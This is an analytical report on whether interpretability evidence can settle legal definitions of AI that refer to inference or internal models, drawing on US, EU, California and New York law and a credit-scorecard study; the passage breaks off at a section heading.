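# Can interpretability evidence settle legal tests that refer to inference, abstraction or internal models?

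## The legal wording and what interpretability can measure

United States federal law (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The definition's second sentence describes such systems as ones that "perceive" environments, "abstract such perceptions into models" and "use model inference" to arrive at options. The European Union's AI Act and California's statute on the largest AI models more briefly describe a system that "infers" how to generate its outputs. A proposed amendment to US law goes further and refers to a system's "internal model of itself".

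Each of these phrases is a possible statutory test, a condition that a system must meet for a law to apply to it. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, seems like the natural source of evidence on such tests because its researchers look for internal models and the computations that use them. A test is adjudicable if a court or regulator can decide it on evidence that people can obtain and check. Whether interpretability findings could make these tests adjudicable depends first on what the words mean.

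### The second sentence of the federal definition

The definition became law on 1 January 2021. It is in the opening section of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, which mostly concerns federal offices, advisory committees and research institutes. The definition's first sentence uses the word "means", which usually marks a definition in a statute. The second says that "Artificial intelligence systems use machine and human-based inputs to" do three things: perceive "real and virtual environments", turn what they perceive into models by analysing it "in an automated manner", and apply those models to come up with options.

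A court could reasonably read the list in the second sentence as adding conditions, so that a system must perceive, abstract and infer to count as artificial intelligence. Courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect, and the first sentence on its own is very broad. A spreadsheet that projects next month's sales makes a prediction for an objective that a person set, so it would arguably count as artificial intelligence if the second sentence did not narrow the definition.

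The grammar, however, suggests that the sentence describes AI systems rather than setting conditions for being one. Its subject is systems that already are artificial intelligence, and the rest says what they do, just as "birds use their wings to fly" describes birds without implying that ostriches are not birds. If the sentence did set conditions, a system would have to perceive both real and virtual environments and take input from both machines and humans. A chess program perceives only a virtual environment, and it would be strange if Congress had meant to exclude chess programs.

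Commentators have tended to read the list as descriptive. In *Lineage Entries* (Custis, Walker and colleagues), a set of Aspen Digital commentaries on AI definitions, the legal educator Nathan Walker treats perceiving, abstracting and inferring as "core functions" and praises the definition for naming no particular technique. He also notes that it dropped an earlier defence statute's phrases about machines that think, learn or act like a human. On balance, the descriptive reading of section 9401(3) seems better.

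The point matters more when another rule borrows the wording, as a U.S. Department of the Treasury rule does. That rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and prohibits US persons from certain transactions with parties from "a country of concern" that work on sensitive technologies. Its entry for *AI system* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the first sentence of the federal definition almost unchanged, then introduces the list with "i.e., a system that". This makes it hard to read the three activities as anything but conditions. The Treasury also narrowed the abstraction condition by requiring that it happen "through automated or algorithmic statistical analysis", which a set of hand-written rules is unlikely to satisfy. An investor could therefore have a financial reason to argue that a foreign company's product abstracts nothing into a model, although a second paragraph of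 the rule also covers any software that operates even partly by using a system that does.

### From the OECD to Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

The federal wording came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In November 2018, an expert group there set up a subgroup to describe an AI system. The description appears in the OECD's *The technical landscape*, a chapter of a 2019 book. Congress later enacted the description's first sentence. The second sentence begins "It does so by" and lists perceiving, abstracting and using model inference. In the source, the list therefore explained how a system does what the first sentence had already defined, which further supports the descriptive reading.

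Congress changed the OECD's "and/or" to "and", which produced the awkward conjunctions, and removed a parenthesis. In the OECD chapter, systems abstract perceptions into models in an automated manner "(e.g. with ML, or manually)", where ML stands for machine learning. Taken literally, that wording is contradictory. The summary of the same book, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, brackets the phrase differently, so that "in an automated manner" and "manually" are alternatives. The experts evidently accepted that an engineer might write the model by hand. The US text mentions only the automated manner. If its second sentence did impose conditions, a system with a handwritten model might fail under US law even though it fits the OECD description that Congress copied.

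However, Congress did not equate artificial intelligence with learning from data. Section 9401 defines machine learning separately as "an application of artificial intelligence", so the drafters could have mentioned learning in the general definition but left it out.

The Recommendation that OECD governments adopted in May 2019 included the first sentence and a line about autonomy, but not the list. The governments revised it in November 2023, changing "make predictions" to "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". In effect, "infers" now stands in for the whole list, because it is the only word in the definition about what happens between input and output.

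OECD staff and experts set a low bar for inference. In a post explaining the revision, they wrote that a system infers when it computes an output by processing its input through one or more models and algorithms. Their example is an image-recognition network, which infers by passing pixels through "a parameterised algebraic expression composed of addition, multiplication, and certain nonlinear operations". The post gives its authors' opinions, not the OECD's official view. If they are right, every neural network that runs infers, and nobody needs to look inside one to establish this.

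Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act uses almost the same wording, but includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the sentence itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traced the definition's history through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found that the OECD revised its text with the EU negotiations in mind, and that the EU's final text then converged on the OECD's. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The regulation added definitions of small and mid-sized companies and narrowed the definition of "safety component". It did not change the 2024 definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to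 the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies the formula to a different term, "artificial intelligence model". The text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack defines this as an engineered or machine-based system that *can* "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". In California, then, the model does the inferring, whereas under the federal definition the system makes models from its perceptions.

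New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align it with the Californian statute from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition and does not mention perceiving or abstracting. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also uses the word "infers".

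The older wording remains in use mainly at the federal level. Walker counts six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump that adopted it between 2023 and 2025. He adds that several states have definitions in the style of the federal act or the OECD, but he doesn't name them. The OECD has had two definitions, so some of those states may well have the newer one.

### Who has duties

The AI Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in Article 3(1), as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) point out. A company whose product does not meet that definition therefore has no duties under the Act as a provider of an AI system.

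In California and New York, the ability to infer is the first of several legal tests. A system that can infer is an artificial intelligence model. If it also has broad training data, a design for general output and the ability to adapt to many tasks, it is a foundation model. If its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, it is a frontier model, and whoever trained it is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, is a *large* frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. In New York, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a large frontier developer violates the law, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

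The biggest developers will therefore seldom dispute the word "infer". A company that has used 10^26 operations for training will find it easier to contest the count or its revenue than to argue that its product does not infer. In *Defining "AI"*, slides for Colorado's AI task force, law professor Margot Kaminski says legislators commonly write a broad definition and use other parts of the law to limit what it covers. She adds that legal definitions differ from technical ones on purpose, so that they survive changes in the technology. An engineer's idea of inference is therefore evidence of what the legal word means, but does not settle it.

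The hard cases are at the other end of the range, such as credit scorecards, forecasting formulas and rule engines. In another of the Aspen commentaries, the machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell complains that the OECD's 2023 wording covers a traditional weather forecast, which runs sensor readings through physics equations to produce predictions that influence what people wear. Hardly anyone calls that AI. For products like these, the meaning of "infers" can decide whether a statute applies.

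### What "inference" and "model" can mean

A lender's scoring system shows how much depends on the meaning of "inference". The system can be written as a formula, *y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* is what the lender knows about an applicant, *y* is the score and *θ* is the set of numbers that determines how much each fact counts.

To find good values for *θ*, the developer runs a program over the records of past borrowers. Statisticians call this inference because it estimates something general from a sample. When a new applicant arrives, the lender enters her details as *x*, leaves *θ* unchanged and computes *y*. Engineers call this step inference too, meaning that the trained model runs. The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, uses the oldest sense of the word, "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". Whether a sum of weighted facts amounts to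 reasoning is debatable.

The EU's phrase combines the first two senses. The system infers "how to generate outputs", which sounds like *f* and *θ*, the results of training, but it does so from "the input it receives", which sounds like *x*, supplied after training. A finished network with fixed *θ* generates outputs without working out afresh how to do so each time someone uses it. In the OECD's post, inference means running the model, while the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, lean towards the building phase.

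Mitchell objects mainly to the third sense. She argues that, outside technical writing, "infer" refers to thinking, so a legal text that applies the word to machines encourages readers to suppose that machines think. Her criticism also applies to "perceive" and "abstract". Congress used both words in a definition that Walker praises for avoiding human analogies.

The word "model" causes more difficulty. Kaminski's slides use it in the engineer's sense, to mean what machine learning produces. Sun and colleagues propose the same sense for present-day neural networks, where the model is the trained parameters together with the architecture, which specifies how the network combines them. In this report, "trained model" refers to that object. It is a file that a company can copy, sell or submit as evidence.

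An internal world model, by contrast, is a state inside a system that corresponds to the state of something outside it and that the system uses. This sense goes back to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook the OECD's experts worked from. In the textbook, an agent has a model if it keeps track of how the world works so that it can predict what it cannot see (Sun and colleagues give the example of food going off in a closed fridge). Only some of the textbook's agents have a model, but the OECD's description implied that all AI systems do. The 2019 chapter defines an AI model as "a representation of all or part of the system's external environment". From here on, "representation" means an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it.

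The chapter's examples do not consistently follow that definition. Its self-driving car has a model of the car and its surroundings and may simulate possible short-term futures, which is an internal world model. Its credit scorer has a statistical formula. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero has "a (stochastic) model of actions", but a model of which move to play does not obviously represent anything outside the program.

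Later OECD texts used the word "model" even more loosely. Sun and colleagues found five uses of "AI model" in a single explanatory memorandum of 2024, including a component of a system, a representation, any function from inputs to outputs, and a world model. The fifth covers systems that learn by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the environment. A system that engineers call model-free can therefore still have an AI model in the memorandum's sense. Sun and colleagues also doubt that a modern chatbot's network is a model of much. They suggest that GPT-3 was a model of the text in its training data after its first round of training, and that further training turned it into, at best, an imprecise model of the perfect assistant.

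The federal phrase "abstract such perceptions into models" has two main senses, which place the abstracting at different times. If "models" means trained models, the perceptions are the training data and the abstracting happens once, before release. If it means internal world models, the system abstracts from its current perceptions, and does so again with every input. The OECD's diagrams support the first reading, since they show model building as a separate process, with machine learning as the example. The statute's grammar supports the second, because it describes the system itself as perceiving and abstracting, in the present tense, and the finished system does not yet exist during training.

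### Inside a neural network

Researchers can measure a neural network's weights and activations. The network turns its input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and applies a simple further step. Training sets the weights, which normally stay the same afterward. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute while the network processes a particular input, so a new photograph produces new activations. California and New York statutes define a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, but they don't define activations. Any internal state that represents the current situation would have to be found among the activations.

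Nobody can read activations by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small predictor that reads one chosen fact from them. For example, a researcher might show several thousand street scenes to a network that drives a car, label each scene by whether the traffic light is red, and record the activations at some layer as a vector *h*. She then fits a simple formula, often a weighted sum *w*·*h* + *b* with a cut-off, that predicts from *h* whether the light is red. If the formula also works on scenes that weren't used to fit it, the activations at that layer carry information about the light.

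The network may encode the light's colour but brake for some other reason, such as the car in front. To find out, a researcher can intervene by changing the activations, for instance by moving *h* along the direction that the probe associates with green, and then letting the remaining layers run. If a car that was about to stop now drives on, and the rest of its behaviour stays the same, the network was using that state. Probes and interventions are the main evidence interpretability can offer a court about what a network contains. They measure how activations relate to facts about the world and to the network's outputs. They can't show whether a network has "perception" or a "model" until someone has settled what relation those words require.

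### Three readings of the legal words

The ambiguities above come down to three readings of phrases such as "infers" or "abstract such perceptions into models".

On the building-process reading, the words concern how developers made the system, for example whether it learned from data. On the performance reading, they concern what the system can do, such as predicting well on new cases. The evidence for this is a behavioural test, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs. On the internal-structure reading, the law depends on what states the system contains and uses.

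The readings give different answers for IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Mitchell lists it among the systems that do not use machine learning and cannot be said to infer in either the everyday or the technical sense. Yet it had a very clear internal world model, because its programmers gave it an explicit record of the board and a procedure for looking six or more moves ahead. A network that has learned to drive is nearly the opposite case, since it uses machine learning but may have no such explicit model.

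| Reading | Main evidence | Deep Blue | A network that learned to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building-process | Design and training records | Fails, if learning from data is required | Passes |
| Performance | Behavioural tests | Passes | Passes if it drives well on unfamiliar roads |
| Internal-structure | Source code, probes, interventions | Passes | Open until someone examines its activations |

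No statute quoted here explicitly chooses among the three readings, though each gives some support to at least one. California and New York require that a system "can" infer, which suits the performance reading because "can" refers to capacity. The EU's "infers how" fits the building process at least as well as it fits use. The federal phrase gives the internal-structure reading its best support, because the OECD text behind it defined a model as a representation of the environment. That support is weaker than it looks, because the OECD also called a credit-scoring formula a model, and judges differ over how much weight drafting history deserves. Which reading is correct is a question of law, and it comes before any question of fact about a particular network.

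The choice of reading largely determines whether interpretability evidence is relevant. Under the performance reading, a regulator can ignore the network's internals. The internal-structure reading requires the regulator to examine them and to have a theory of which internal states count as models. The building-process reading is the least demanding, since a company's own engineering records will often show whether its system learned from data.

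## Records of how a system was built

On the building-process reading, the best evidence is whatever developers recorded while making a system. The EU has developed this reading furthest, in guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in February 2025 and finalized that July. Credit scoring is a good test of the guidelines because the AI Act treats it as high-risk, yet lenders often use statistical methods that are decades old.

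### The building phase

The guidelines rely on Recital 12, a passage in the AI Act's preamble. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, although recitals are not binding by themselves. In Recital 12, the "capability to infer" covers both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The European Commission places the first mainly in the use phase, after release, and the second mainly in the building phase. In the lender's case, scoring an applicant is part of the use phase, and working out how much each fact should count is part of the building phase.

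The Commission then gives more weight to the building phase. Article 3(1) requires that a system infers *how* to generate outputs, and the Commission concludes that this phrase "should be understood as referring to the building phase" because it is broader than deriving a result from an input. The Commission also holds that the elements of the definition need not all be present in both phases. On its view, a network that inferred during training therefore meets the inference requirement, even though its weights stay fixed afterward.

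Recital 12 names two kinds of technique that enable inference while a system is being built. Machine learning approaches learn from data how to achieve an objective. The Commission's example is a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded, as early expert systems for medical diagnosis did.

Expert systems are hard to classify by how they were built, because people supply the rules and the system reasons when it is used, for example when someone enters a patient's symptoms. Recital 12 also excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", which seems to describe many expert systems. Lawyers writing in the Data Protection Report, a legal blog, think the guidelines magnified this contradiction. In practice, to take a product outside the Act, a company would have to show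 that nobody used machine learning to build it and that it has no inference engine or similar machinery. A programmer could check the second point in the source code.

### Systems that infer but fall outside

The Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition, even though some can infer "in a narrow manner". One group, systems for improving mathematical optimisation, includes a learned approximation of cloud physics that speeds up a weather simulation. Another, basic data processing, covers database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. A third, simple prediction systems, includes one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

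The remaining group is classical heuristics. The example is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm to search ahead and choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad, which is roughly how Deep Blue worked. But paragraph 39 of the guidelines includes "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, and minimax is a search method, so Deep Blue could either count as an AI system or be excluded.

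Paragraph 42 is more problematic. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Logistic regression, a standard way to score credit, converts a weighted sum of facts about an applicant into a probability. The Commission's reason is that "those models" have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

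According to Recital 12, however, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so a model with that capacity must transcend basic data processing. Paragraph 46 of the guidelines adds to the problem by defining basic data processing as work without any learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". An analyst must fit a regression to data before using it, so regression does not meet that definition.

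Paragraph 49 applies a different criterion, excluding any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, even if the system technically relies on machine learning. Suppose a company trains a large network to predict share prices and finds that it does no better than the historical average. Taken literally, paragraph 49 means the network is not an AI system. Training records can't show whether this exclusion applies. A regulator would have to build the simple rule, run it on the same data as the network and compare the results.

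The guidelines therefore start from the building-process reading but use the performance reading for one of the exclusions. Paragraph 42 also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing.

### The dispute over logistic regression

How much paragraph 42 excludes depends partly on its grammar, because regression could be an example either of an excluded system or of an established method that excluded systems speed up.

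Banks wanted the first reading. In December 2024, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported on their lobbying in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, and wrote that the Commission had told EU governments it considered such techniques artificial intelligence (Bertuzzi, 2024). When the guidelines appeared on 6 February 2025, he summarised them as excluding systems based on logistic regression, in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

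The next day the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation, interpreted the same text the opposite way. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relied on paragraph 45, which distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computational performance from adjustments to its "decision making models". ICCL concluded that a regression that helps decide who gets a benefit stays within the Act, because it involves the second kind of adjustment. ICCL also said that how long a method has been used should be irrelevant, and called the exclusion based on performance strange.

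Sonia Cissé, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, raised a related objection in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*. She found it odd to exclude optimisation, since many AI tools solve optimisation problems. She also suspected that the exclusion of weather models depends on what a system is for rather than on the technology. She and ICCL were responding to the February version, but the passages they criticised are still in the July text.

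ICCL's reading makes better sense of paragraph 45, but the phrase "those models" in paragraph 42 suggests that the Commission meant the regression models themselves. Banking supervisors were also unsure. In November 2025, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), an article in the European Central Bank's supervision newsletter, noted that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

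The best defence of the guidelines is that a more precise text might have been worse. The first draft of the AI Act listed techniques, including general statistical methods, and critics complained that it would cover a lot of conventional software. Others worried that any list would go out of date. Under Recital 12 the definition is meant to be flexible, so the Commission warns against applying it mechanically. Cissé, despite her criticisms, agrees that a bright line is impossible and compares the problem to copyright, where courts have never fixed the boundary between an idea and its expression. The guidelines are also not binding, so the Court of Justice of the EU, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively, can ignore a badly chosen example.

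The Commission adds that the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems anyway. Cissé similarly argues that the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. This argument is persuasive for chatbots, but less so for credit scoring. Annex III of the Act lists the evaluation of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and DLA Piper (2026) describes classification under that entry as a significant focus for the financial sector. Lenders can consult the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for help in deciding whether an AI system is high-risk, but they first need to establish that their scoring system counts as AI.

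The Data Protection Report puts the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties at 3% of annual worldwide turnover. The European Parliament says those duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit scorers, from 2 December 2027.

In the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the bank proposed that lawmakers expressly exclude linear and logistic regression from high-risk AI when lenders use them for credit scoring, and named paragraph 42 as one place to clarify this. It argued that people can fully explain such models through a small, stable set of parameters. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, wanted regression excluded from the definition of an AI system altogether, but lawmakers left the definition unchanged in July 2026.

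### Levels of inference

Maximilian Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven, researchers at a German Fraunhofer institute, try to classify these cases more systematically in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026). They start from statistical learning theory, in which a learning procedure selects a function from a set of permitted functions, called the hypothesis space, to fit the data and work on new cases. They sort systems into levels by how much of that function the data can determine.

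| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed mapping | Nothing | A hand-written rule that rejects applicants below a certain income |
| 1: parametric adaptation | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2: structural selection | Which of several predefined structures to use | A program that chooses which facts go into a regression |
| 3a: explicit construction | The structure itself, as readable rules | A decision tree |
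| 3b: implicit construction | The structure itself, as similarities between cases | Classifying a case by its most similar past cases |
| 4: representational construction | The features from which the system computes its outputs | A deep neural network |

At level 1, an analyst might fit the parabola *h*(*x*) = *ax*² + *bx* + *c* to some data. The data determine *a*, *b* and *c*, but they cannot give the curve two peaks. At level 4, a network learns which features of its input to compute, and these features appear among its activations.

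Poretschkin and Naeven are confident that level 0 is outside the legal definition and that levels 3 and 4 are inside, but they do not claim to know where the line falls. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, level 1 is outside too and level 2 is uncertain. However, they point out that fitting a regression is an optimisation, like training any other machine-learning model, and that even a fitted regression could be called a model "derived" from data.

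Article 3(29) of the Act gives the broader view some support. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, it defines training data as data for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters", which is what happens at level 1. But the definition only covers data for something that is already an AI system, so it does not imply that everything with fitted parameters is one.

The levels classify the learning procedure, regardless of what it produces. A deep network would therefore be at level 4 even if training left it computing little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. An interpretability researcher might discover this, but the network's level would not change. Poretschkin and Naeven considered measuring the size of the hypothesis space by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the permitted functions can sort into two classes in every possible way, but left it out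 because it can be hard to calculate.

The boundaries are also less sharp than they appear in the table. Poretschkin and Naeven give the example of a program that divides a range from 0 to 100 at whole numbers. With one cut-off there are 99 possibilities. A person could list these in advance, so the program is only selecting one. With ten cut-offs there are about 15.6 trillion possibilities, and it is more natural to say that the program constructs the division from the data. No particular number of possibilities separates level 2 from level 3.

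The framework covers only systems that learn, so it offers no help with expert systems.

### Two credit scorecards

Poretschkin and Naeven tried out their levels on two scorecards they built from *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset of 150,000 borrower records. Each record contains ten facts about a borrower and whether the borrower defaulted, meaning they fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. The researchers dropped age and number of dependents for ethical reasons. They used 70% of the records to build the scorecards and the rest to test them.

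A scorecard is a table of points. For each fact about an applicant, such as monthly income, the lender finds the range the applicant falls into, then adds up the points for those ranges, which analysts call bins. To make a scorecard, analysts divide each fact into bins, decide which facts to keep and calculate the points for each bin.

In the last step for both scorecards, the researchers gave each bin a "weight of evidence", the natural logarithm of the bin's share of all good payers divided by its share of all defaulters. In one of their preliminary tables, the lowest income bin contained 13.1% of the good payers and 17.6% of the defaulters, so its weight of evidence was ln(0.131/0.176), or about −0.30. They then used logistic regression to determine how much each fact should count, and scaled the results so that 20 extra points doubled the odds of avoiding default.

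A decision-tree program chose the bins for the semi-automated scorecard. It looked for the cut-off that best separated defaulters from good payers, then repeated the search within each resulting group. It measured separation by the fall in entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the proportion of each outcome in a group. Entropy is zero when everyone in the group has the same outcome and highest when half of them default. The researchers set some limits, such as a minimum of 5% of borrowers in every bin. Another program then added facts to the regression one at a time, as long as each addition improved a measure of accuracy by at least 0.002.

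For the manual scorecard, the researchers studied tables of default rates and adjusted the cut-offs by hand. They wanted bins that they could explain and that separated defaulters from good payers well. They kept each fact whose bins passed a fixed threshold for this separation.

Poretschkin and Naeven rate each system at the level of its highest-rated component. The semi-automated scorecard is at level 3a because of its tree. The manual scorecard is at level 1 because only its regression learned from data.

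On the test records, the two scorecards performed almost equally well.

| Scorecard | Level | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated | 3a | 0.8517 | 0.3737 |
| Manual | 1 | 0.8502 | 0.3602 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a scorecard gives a randomly chosen defaulter a worse score than a randomly chosen good payer. Guessing would yield 0.5. The semi-automated scorecard orders about 15 more such pairs correctly out of every 10,000.

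Average precision is more demanding when defaults are rare. To calculate it, an analyst ranks everyone from riskiest to safest, works out at each defaulter what proportion of the people so far have defaulted, and averages these proportions. A random ranking would score roughly the overall default rate, which was 6.7% in the records used to build the scorecards. Both scorecards do far better. The gap between them is more noticeable on this measure, at about 4% of the manual scorecard's result, but it comes from a single split of the data and could partly be luck.

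The scorecards also look alike, sharing five of their six facts. Three of those count a borrower's late payments of different lengths, and the program and the researchers chose identical bins for them. For payments 30 to 59 days late, both scorecards separate borrowers with none, one, and two or more. The semi-automated scorecard gives them 8, −13 and −28 points, and the manual one gives 8, −14 and −29. The points differ slightly because the regression takes all the other facts into account. Monthly income allows many more cut-offs, and the program divided it into eight bins while the researchers used five.

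### Identical scorecards with different histories

Suppose two lenders score applicants only on those three counts of late payments, using the same past records. One sets the bins with the tree program and the other sets them by hand. They arrive at the same bins, so their regressions have the same inputs and produce the same weights. The scorecards are identical, but the first is at level 3a and the second is at level 1. If the legal line falls between those levels, only the first lender has an AI system.

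Anyone can read every number in the finished scorecards, but no inspection of them could reveal which is which. The scorecards are identical, so any method that examines only the finished system, including a better probe, must give the same answer for both. Poretschkin and Naeven make the related point that a regulator who looked only at the final regression would misclassify their own semi-automated scorecard.

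Even if a tree choosing between so few cut-offs is really at level 2, the lenders would still differ in legal status if the line fell between levels 1 and 2. They would have the same status only if both scorecards were on the same side of the line, for example because the courts decided that fitting any regression is inference.

A law can sensibly depend on history. An inspector may be unable to tell whether an egg is organic by examining it, and so checks the farm's records. That history matters because buyers care how the farmer treated the hens. An applicant rejected by a scorecard, however, is in the same position whether a program or a person chose the bins. The European Central Bank's argument for excluding regression also applies equally to both scorecards, since both are easy to explain. Courts may therefore be able to apply a test of history even when it has little to do with the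 harm that the law is meant to prevent.

It may also be easy to avoid. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the scorecard stays at level 3a if a person merges two similar bins from the tree, but replacing the cut-offs entirely with human choices "destroys the capability to infer". On their figures, a lender could replace the cut-offs this way and lose very little accuracy. They do not discuss intermediate cases, such as an analyst who rounds the program's cut-off of 3,332.5 to 3,300.

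Data did influence the manual scorecard's bins, through the researchers, who consulted default rates and kept adjusting the bins to improve the separation. Poretschkin and Naeven classify this step as level 0 because human reasoning determined the structure. This classification fits Recital 12's exclusion of rules that people alone define, but it depends on whether a person or an algorithm searched for the bins.

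Paragraph 49 could even reverse the outcome. If regression with hand-made bins is a "basic statistical learning rule", the manual scorecard is good evidence that such a rule can nearly match the semi-automated scorecard. The semi-automated scorecard might then fall outside the Act despite how it was built. However, the exclusion probably does not cover this case, since the Commission's examples are mostly simple averages.

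### Which documents would decide it

A regulator classifying a scorecard would need to know what set each cut-off, how the lender chose the facts and what people changed afterward. The regulator could learn most of this from the program code, its version history, the training data and any notes from staff who approved changes.

With the code and data, the regulator could also rerun the procedure. Poretschkin and Naeven published their notebooks, so anyone can try this with their scorecards. If the tree program returned the same seven income cut-offs, it would be very unlikely that an analyst had chosen them independently. A match on the late-payment bins would be much weaker evidence, since a person working alone chose the same ones.

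The AI Act already requires a good deal of this information. Under Annex IV, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act website, the technical documentation must describe "the methods and steps performed for the development of the AI system", including any use of pre-trained systems. Developers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to Hogan Lovells. Dates also matter because the Act has a grace period for older systems. The July 2026 amendments clarified the scope of that period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

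However, Article 11 requires this documentation only for high-risk AI systems (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 11 Technical Documentation*). A lender that believes its scorecard is not an AI system has no duty to produce the records that would show whether it is right. Those records would be missing whether the lender was honestly mistaken or deliberately evading the law.

The gap is probably smaller at banks. The European Central Bank says that supervisors already examine regression models closely, and Poretschkin and Naeven describe documentation and formal approval as normal parts of scorecard development. Companies outside banking may keep fewer records. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring everyone who scores credit to keep a short record of how they built the system, whether or not it counts as AI.

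### When records are missing

Without records, an investigator can still look for traces in the finished system. Six of the seven income cut-offs in the semi-automated scorecard end in .5. The tree software places a cut-off halfway between two neighbouring values in the data, and those values are usually whole numbers. The researchers' own cut-offs were 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000. An investigator who found a cut-off of 3,332.5 would have good reason to suspect that a program had chosen it. But a person can also type 3,332.5. The evidence is least reliable when someone has a motive to mislead, because a lender that wanted to hide the program's role could round the number.

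A regulator hardly needs to investigate whether a large neural network was trained. Nobody writes billions of weights by hand, so the file of weights is itself convincing evidence of training, even if the regulator does not know what any of them do.

Interpretability could be more useful for a product that combines hand-written rules with a trained network. A lender might claim that the network only monitors the system and does not affect anyone's score. Since Poretschkin and Naeven recommend assessing the whole workflow, a regulator would want to check that claim. The regulator could do so by intervening on the network's activations, though an engineer could often learn the same thing by disconnecting the network.

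A company might also claim that its experts wrote a set of rules when a programmer had actually extracted them from a trained network. Investigators who had the network could compare it with the rules. Shared mistakes on unusual cases would suggest copying, and similar intermediate steps in both might strengthen the suspicion. This evidence would still be circumstantial, and a surviving training log or an email from the programmer would usually be more convincing.

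## Theories of what makes an internal state a model

The internal-structure reading requires a court to decide whether some state inside a system corresponds to something outside it and whether the system uses that state. Philosophers have long disagreed about what "corresponds" and "uses" should mean, and a few deny that there are any facts of this kind.

Machine learning researchers use terms too loosely to help decide which internal states are models. Jacqueline Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that they often call any internal state of a neural network a "representation". On that usage, every network would pass a test that required one. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) say in *Beyond World Models* that "world model" has no universally accepted definition. They adopt one on which a world model tracks objects, their states and the rules by which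 those states change.

Three devices help show how the theories differ. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms and turns off the furnace at a set temperature. A robot vacuum has built a floor plan of a flat, stored as a grid of squares marked clear or blocked, and uses it to work out a route whenever it needs to return to its charger. Another vacuum has only a lookup table that gives the direction to move from each spot in the flat to reach its charger. Engineers know how all three work, so any disagreement about which of them contain models must come from the theories.

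### Trying things out in the head

The idea that minds contain models owes a lot to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he suggested that an animal might carry in its head a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out several actions on the model, choose the best and prepare for events before they happened. The model need not look like what it represents. One of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys whose combined motion rises and falls as the tide does.

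The vacuum with the floor plan fits this description because it searches for a route on the grid before it moves, whereas the thermostat and the lookup table don't try anything out. But Craik was proposing a hypothesis about brains, and he did not fully settle what makes one thing a model of another. Later philosophers have mostly based their answers either on causes and functions or on shared structure.

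### Information and function

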